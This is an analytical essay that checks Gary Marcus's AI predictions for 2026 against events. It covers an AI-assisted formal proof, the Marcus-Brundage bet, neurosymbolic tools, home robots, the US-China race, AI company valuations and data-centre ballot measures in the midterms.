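The chess comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions in ordinary language. The point about human guidance is true of this proof but not of the year's mathematics as a whole. Torres cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasted the proof with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. Marcus also complained that a 250,000-page proof was "hardly elegant". Within days, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

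Marcus's view of checking is much better supported. He predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and METR's results on judgement are consistent with this. A proof checker can reject any number of wrong attempts with certainty and little computation, but no one has a comparable tool for checking a business plan or a medical diagnosis.

### The Marcus-Brundage bet

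On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage set out a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on ten tasks, none of which involves physical action. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both agree that eight would be strong evidence of generality. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide, with broad discretion and months to do so if necessary.

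At those odds, Brundage would need a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even, far more than Metaculus forecasters gave him in January 2025. However, both men have pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, so the bet mainly decides who picks the charity.

In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". But the bet is about what is technically feasible at a modest cost, with a suggested budget of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. AI can therefore pass a task that nobody has yet given it. The grades below are rough judgements by that standard as of 6 December 2026.

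| Task | Feasible now? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, with its jokes and twists, and summarise it accurately | Unclear | One invented detail would fail it |
| Answer questions about the plot and characters of a new novel | Probably | Taylor thought AI could perhaps do it in 2025 |
| Write obituaries and short biographies to New York Times standard without hallucinations | Unclear | Models can look facts up but still invent some |
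| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Not yet | Slow or weak play in recent tests |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Probably | Software can check that each case exists |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Unclear | Long tasks are in reach, but reliability is not certain |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not yet | No accepted example |
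| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not yet | No accepted example |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Unclear | Judges could disagree about which proofs qualify |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably | AI can already write very hard formal proofs |

Cotra gives the best evidence on games. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play and about 112,000 steps, and Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June. Both are old games with many guides online. At the card game Slay the Spire, agents using software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. The bet requires mastery of the basics rather than expert play, but it covers "almost any" new game and also requires solutions to original puzzles.

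The Riemann proof does not settle the programming task, although even its short version is a 76,000-line program that a computer has checked. Alpöge is an expert and was aiming at an exact formal statement, whereas the bet requires code from a description in ordinary language or from conversation with a non-expert. Much of the difficulty in that task is working out what the person wants.

The Riemann proof also doesn't count toward the last task, which requires AI to translate a proof from ordinary language into formal language. Alpöge released no human-readable paper, so there was no published proof to translate. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (Voss, 2026) mentions Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is closer because mathematicians had published a proof of that theorem in the 1990s. But the task covers "arbitrary" proofs,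 and this is only one famous theorem. Under a clarified rule, the AI must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, though only papers that build on results in or near existing formal libraries. Someone must also confirm that each formal statement means the same as the original.

So AI can probably do three of the tasks, and four more are uncertain. Marcus's "approximately zero" is defensible only if he counts just the tasks that somebody has shown AI can do to the bet's full standard. Even if all seven counted for Brundage, he would still need one of the three remaining tasks, which involve games, books and screenplays, to win. Marcus is still more likely to win, but less so than in January 2025, and AI could easily manage the games task by the end of 2027.

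### Does an LLM with tools prove Marcus right?

Marcus thinks the year vindicated neurosymbolic AI. After the source code of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, leaked, he pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line component at its centre, built largely from if-then rules with 486 branch points. He called Claude Code neurosymbolic and argued that any LLM that calls code uses symbolic AI for an important part of the work. In May, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools in Claude Code and denied that its success was "a victory for pure LLMs".

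Marcus was using this definition before the result. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* includes computer code among the symbolic systems that he has considered indispensable since *The Algebraic Mind*. He argues that neural networks learn well but generalise badly, while symbolic systems do the reverse, so each can make up for the other's weakness. The Riemann proof is a good example, because nobody would have trusted an LLM to write 17 million correct lines in a row without Lean to check them.

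The opposite answer is that the LLM did the hard part. Lean checks whether a step is valid but doesn't supply the idea for it. Mathematicians had been using Lean for years, and nobody proved anything like the Riemann hypothesis with it until LLMs became good enough to help. A problem that nobody could solve for 167 years is also not one of the familiar cases that Marcus thinks neural networks can handle. His definition would also cover some very crude systems. One commenter on his Claude Code post noted that OpenAI was already filtering GPT-3's output with simple text matching.

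Marcus was right that LLMs would need symbolic tools, but he underestimated what LLMs could do with them. A fairer way to divide the credit between the model and the tools would be to test different models with the same tools, then test the same model without tools. Models won Olympiad gold medals in 2025 without a proof checker, which suggests that the LLM would deserve a large share.

The forecast that work on new approaches would escalate was correct, but it was an easy one. Early in 2026, investors put about $1 billion into each of two world-model start-ups, Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a purely symbolic program, built on a tiny budget, that scored 13 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, for a small fraction of a cent per task. Combined with a neural system,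 it scored about 32 per cent on a contest leaderboard, which was better than either alone, according to the paper. But the two start-up investments together come to about a fifth of the reported cost of the Claude 5.5 models, and the leading systems are still LLMs with tools. Marcus has not been shown to be right on the stricter test of whether new approaches gained ground on LLMs.

His AGI forecast is correct for 2026 so far, because models that fall short of Epoch's standard for an employee cannot do nearly all the mental work that people do, however good they are at mathematics. The forecast for 2027 is much less safe than it looked when he made it. In November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which means progress at twice the earlier pace,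 plausibly because AI is automating the research. If that acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation could fail if AI research comes to depend on judgement that models still lack, such as knowing which experiments are worth running. Marcus has also softened slightly. On 13 November he repeated that LLMs lacked reliability but allowed that there was "an argument that things are improving".

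## The forecasts on robots, national rivalry, investors and voters

As of 6 December 2026, Marcus is right about the race between countries and about the midterms. He is probably right about household robots and probably wrong that the AI bubble peaked in 2025.

### Household robots

The prototype in the two reviews Marcus cited was NEO, a humanoid made by 1X. Joanna Stern tested it for the Wall Street Journal in October 2025. It took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, and a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. 1X nevertheless began taking $200 deposits that month. The robot cost $20,000, or $499 a month, and the company promised the first American deliveries for 2026. If NEO could not do a chore by itself, the owner could book a 1X employee to operate it remotely, and the employee would see the home through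 its cameras.

At the start of 2026, NEO was the only one of the three best-known American home humanoids that a household could order. Figure had shown a new model designed for homes but had set no date for selling it to the public. Tesla was further from selling its robot, Optimus. Elon Musk had expected Tesla to build several thousand of them in 2025, but in January 2026 he admitted that none was doing material work in its factories. He said at Davos that sales to the public might begin by the end of 2027, which would be too late to count against Marcus's forecast, even on Tesla's own timetable.

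Rodney Brooks gave the main technical reason for doubt in his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Several companies hope that robots will learn chores from videos of people doing them, much as LLMs learned from text. Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on touch, which video does not record. He also thinks that full-sized walking robots are dangerous when they fall, and advises people to stay at least three metres away from them. NEO is light and soft, which reduces the danger from a fall but does not provide the missing sense of touch. Brooks has a commercial interest, since he co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

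Companies were already selling humanoid robots, but Marcus was writing about domestic ones. The Chinese company Unitree said it had shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Most went to laboratories, universities and businesses.

His forecast is **probably correct**. For it to be wrong, 1X would have had to deliver thousands of NEOs that did useful chores without an operator, little more than a year after a demonstration in which the operator did everything. This verdict is provisional because it is based on the companies' plans and NEO's early performance, not on a count of robots in homes this December.

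### The race between countries

Marcus went further than his forecast in a post on 21 July, writing in the title that China "has all but caught up". According to a summary by the Japanese site TechFeed, his main example was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. He put it level with the top American models, although its weights were open, so anyone could download and run it for free. He also cited models from Zhipu and Alibaba.

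The words "all but" in that title are an important qualification. Moonshot released a stronger model, K3.1 Pro, in October. Sebastian Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best closed American models were still some months ahead. In November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, but this time it did not release the weights.

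A lag of a few months matters more than it used to. Suppose a Chinese model is six months behind and the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can manage, doubles every 3.6 months. The Chinese model's horizon would then be about a third as long as the leader's (2^(−6/3.6) ≈ 0.31). That is a real disadvantage, but six months of work would remove it if the leader stood still.

A decisive lead would be one that the second country could not close by copying methods and spending more. The United States could get one in two ways. The first is to deny China the chips it needs, though Chinese developers are working around that. The Chinese company MiniMax optimised M4, a very large open model, for chips from Huawei and Alibaba, according to a report linked in EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The second is for American companies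 to automate their own research so thoroughly that every month of lead helps them gain another. Anthropic's acceleration this year makes that more plausible than it was when Marcus wrote, but it has not happened yet.

The gap is much wider in revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of business spending on LLM APIs at 55 per cent, nearly twice OpenAI's. By that estimate, the two companies together have more than four-fifths of the market. But Marcus predicted that rivals would copy the technology, and they have. His forecast is **correct so far**, though his July claim is a little too strong.

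The July post was mainly about what the United States should do. Marcus set out seven options, including doing nothing, banning Chinese models and bailing out the big AI companies, which he ruled out. He preferred making AI a global public good through something like CERN, the European physics laboratory that shares its results with the world. Another option was for the government to buy OpenAI and Anthropic very cheaply and turn them into national laboratories, on the grounds that neither was making money. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion four months later.

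### The bubble

Marcus dated the peak of the bubble to autumn 2025 but allowed that valuations might rise before they fell. They rose enormously.

Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. In November 2026 it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that it had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic was worth about $350 billion in November 2025. A year later it sold shares to the public at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78. The Business Times (2026), in *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion...*, called this the largest stock-market debut on record. Extra shares and a private sale to seven technology companies brought the total raised to about $119.5 billion.

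Anthropic's shares then swung wildly. They passed $111 on the first day and fell to $73.85 on 25 November, before closing at a record $121.04 on 3 December, according to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion at about that price. Some outlets give much lower totals, probably because they leave out shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. The slump and the recovery are weak evidence about the company's prospects. The public offering covered only around 6 per cent of the shares, so modest buying or selling could move the price a long way, and the rebound came around the time Anthropic joined an index of large companies.

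#### The case that the bubble is bursting

On 13 November, six days before Anthropic's debut, Marcus wrote that generative AI was unravelling financially, citing numbers that "sure look like a bubble popping to me". Over six months, he wrote, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29 per cent, Oracle's 35 per cent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, 54 per cent. Investors had also cut their expectations for Anthropic from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

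Marcus's argument also covered Nvidia's investments in the companies that buy its chips. He thought some of them could not survive without Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had just resigned amid a personal scandal, and Marcus expected the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, to be less willing to make such bets. He asked whether Nvidia would still put money into Anthropic's share sale.

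EconoTimes lists Nvidia among the buyers in the $26 billion private sale, alongside Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom. That answers Marcus's immediate question but not his wider worry, because several of those investors also sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, so some of their money will come back to them as revenue.

Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, reported that OpenAI was also falling short of its fundraising goals, and the company has since put off its stock-market debut until 2027. But these signs of doubt date from the autumn of 2026, a year after the supposed turning point. Marcus blamed the November falls on Huang's departure and the Democrats' victory in the midterms, neither of which had happened in 2025. He also admitted that "hypey valuations persisted a *lot* longer than I expected".

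Nvidia's fall is recent too. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) reports that the shares had set a record in October. If that and Marcus's figure are both right, the shares lost much more in about six weeks than they had gained since May. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) reports that Nvidia dropped 12.75 per cent in the week of Huang's exit while the main American share indexes rose, so the fall did not clearly reflect doubts about AI. Oracle fits Marcus's account best, because its shares fell in late 2025 and have done badly again this year.

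#### Revenue and losses

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in latest reported quarter | $10 billion | $17 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | About 50% | About 50% | 20% |
| Result | Operating loss of over $10.9 billion | Operating loss of roughly $0.5 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion |
| Money from investors in recent share sales | $11 billion | $119.5 billion | None; it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter |

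Anthropic's loss in the table is an estimate. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times larger, but warns that the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable. The Nvidia figures come from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and OpenAI's loss comes from Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

OpenAI is therefore still losing more than a dollar for every dollar it earns. Its growth may also be slowing, since its annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. Landymore writes that this was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors to expect. Marcus's old claim that the model companies would struggle to make a profit remains true of OpenAI, and Anthropic has not reliably disproved it. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic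 Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026). That is about nine times its revenue for the year and far out of line with its recent quarters, so the figure probably includes large accounting charges as well as actual spending.

The case against Marcus rests on Anthropic's revenue growth. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reported that the company's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion. Its revenue in a single quarter is now almost four times that. EconoTimes adds that a typical customer was spending about nine times as much as a year before, which is hard to explain if customers find the product useless. Marcus cites studies in which companies got little return from AI, but for both findings to be true, those companies would have to be very different from Anthropic's customers.

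OpenAI's revenue has even grown faster than its valuation. At New Year, Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026*, a set of forecasts from an AI news site, put the valuation OpenAI was seeking at roughly 40 times its annualised revenue. By November the ratio had fallen to 25. By that measure, OpenAI's valuation had become easier to justify, even though it was about 50% higher than the $830 billion the company was reportedly seeking at New Year.

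None of this rules out a crash. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in a quarter, about four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Other companies also buy Nvidia's chips, but someone must eventually earn enough from AI to pay for them. Transformer cited an estimate by the consultancy Bain & Company that AI companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030. At their latest pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about 6 per cent of that.

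Marcus's forecast of when AI would peak is probably wrong. He was right that profits would be scarce, but investors put record sums into AI in 2026, and the two leading model companies are worth far more than they were at the time he gave for the peak. A crash next year would not make his timing correct.

#### A bet with numbers

A bet between Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, and Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, shows what a more precise forecast looks like. Abramovitch bet that the AI market would not crash by the end of 2026. Ellen would pay $5,000 if there was no crash, and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was one. They defined a crash as revenue falling below set levels for at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business.

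At those odds, Ellen needed at least a one in six chance of winning to break even. He first put his chance at about one in four, but later cut it to one in eight, which meant he expected to lose money. Abramovitch put it at about 4 per cent. By early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned more than the bet required of them for the whole year, so two of the three events could no longer happen. Abramovitch asked for his money about ten months early.

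The result does not refute Gary Marcus, whose forecast was about investors. Ellen had thought a crash would most likely hit investment while customers kept paying for subscriptions, so the measure he bet on could miss the crash he expected. But both men could see who had won the bet, and nobody can settle Marcus's forecast as clearly.

### The backlash and the midterms

Marcus's prediction that AI would be an issue in the midterms is **correct**. By CNBC's count, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction on 3 November. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that the industry lost almost all of them, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

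The issue also reached national politics. The Democrats made large gains, and Tangermann writes that lawmakers who ran against data centres are set to take control of Congress early next year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) said that the result had raised fears of closer scrutiny of the industry. However, the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so the Democrats' victory shouldn't be attributed to AI. Voters may also oppose data centres without opposing generative AI, since someone who uses ChatGPT every day may still not want to live next to a data centre.

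Hostility to AI itself was nevertheless common before the campaign began. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. AI also attracted far more campaign money than in any earlier American election. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports more regulation.

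Deregulation advanced less than Trump wanted. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel those laws by itself. In July 2025 the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a bill. A Congress with many opponents of data centres is unlikely to be more willing to pass such a ban.

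Marcus's claim that Trump would begin to distance himself from pro-AI policies by the end of 2026 is **unproven and probably wrong**. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for the most advanced models. David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Trump may not share his adviser's opinion, but it suggests that the White House is not backing away from the industry. The election gives Trump a new reason to change course, though only three weeks of the year remain.

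### How distinctive were these forecasts?

Several of Marcus's forecasts were common at the time. Transformer's writers also expected the bubble to deflate or burst, Democrats to campaign against AI, and world models to attract more attention. They were more specific than Marcus about the midterms. Celia Ford predicted that many Democrats would run against AI, especially in closely contested areas affected by data centres. Shakeel Hashim expected Leading the Future to win some races but not to get the friendly Congress it wanted.

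Transformer's list also contained a forecast that Marcus would not have made. Hashim, who had spent Christmas using Anthropic's programming agent, predicted that AI's effects would start to show in the economy, that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic would keep soaring, and that by the end of 2026 nobody would still be talking about an AI slowdown. He was right about the valuations and mostly right about the slowdown. One reader was amused that the list predicted both a crash and soaring valuations. Different people had written the entries, and the two predictions were unlikely to both be wrong.

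Marcus's entry in Politico's list of 15 possible shocks was much more distinctive. Raw Story quotes his prediction that generative AI would "start to look like a fad, a solution in search of a problem". Voters did turn against data centres, as he predicted in the same entry, but generative AI brings in $17 billion a quarter from one company's customers, which is unusual for a fad.

The bubble forecast should count against Marcus more, because he put it on his main list. Many people predicted a crash, but Marcus also claimed that the peak had already passed, and that claim now looks wrong. He did better on national rivalry. He had been arguing since early 2025 that the United States would not win the AI race, while many American politicians and executives were still talking about how to win it.
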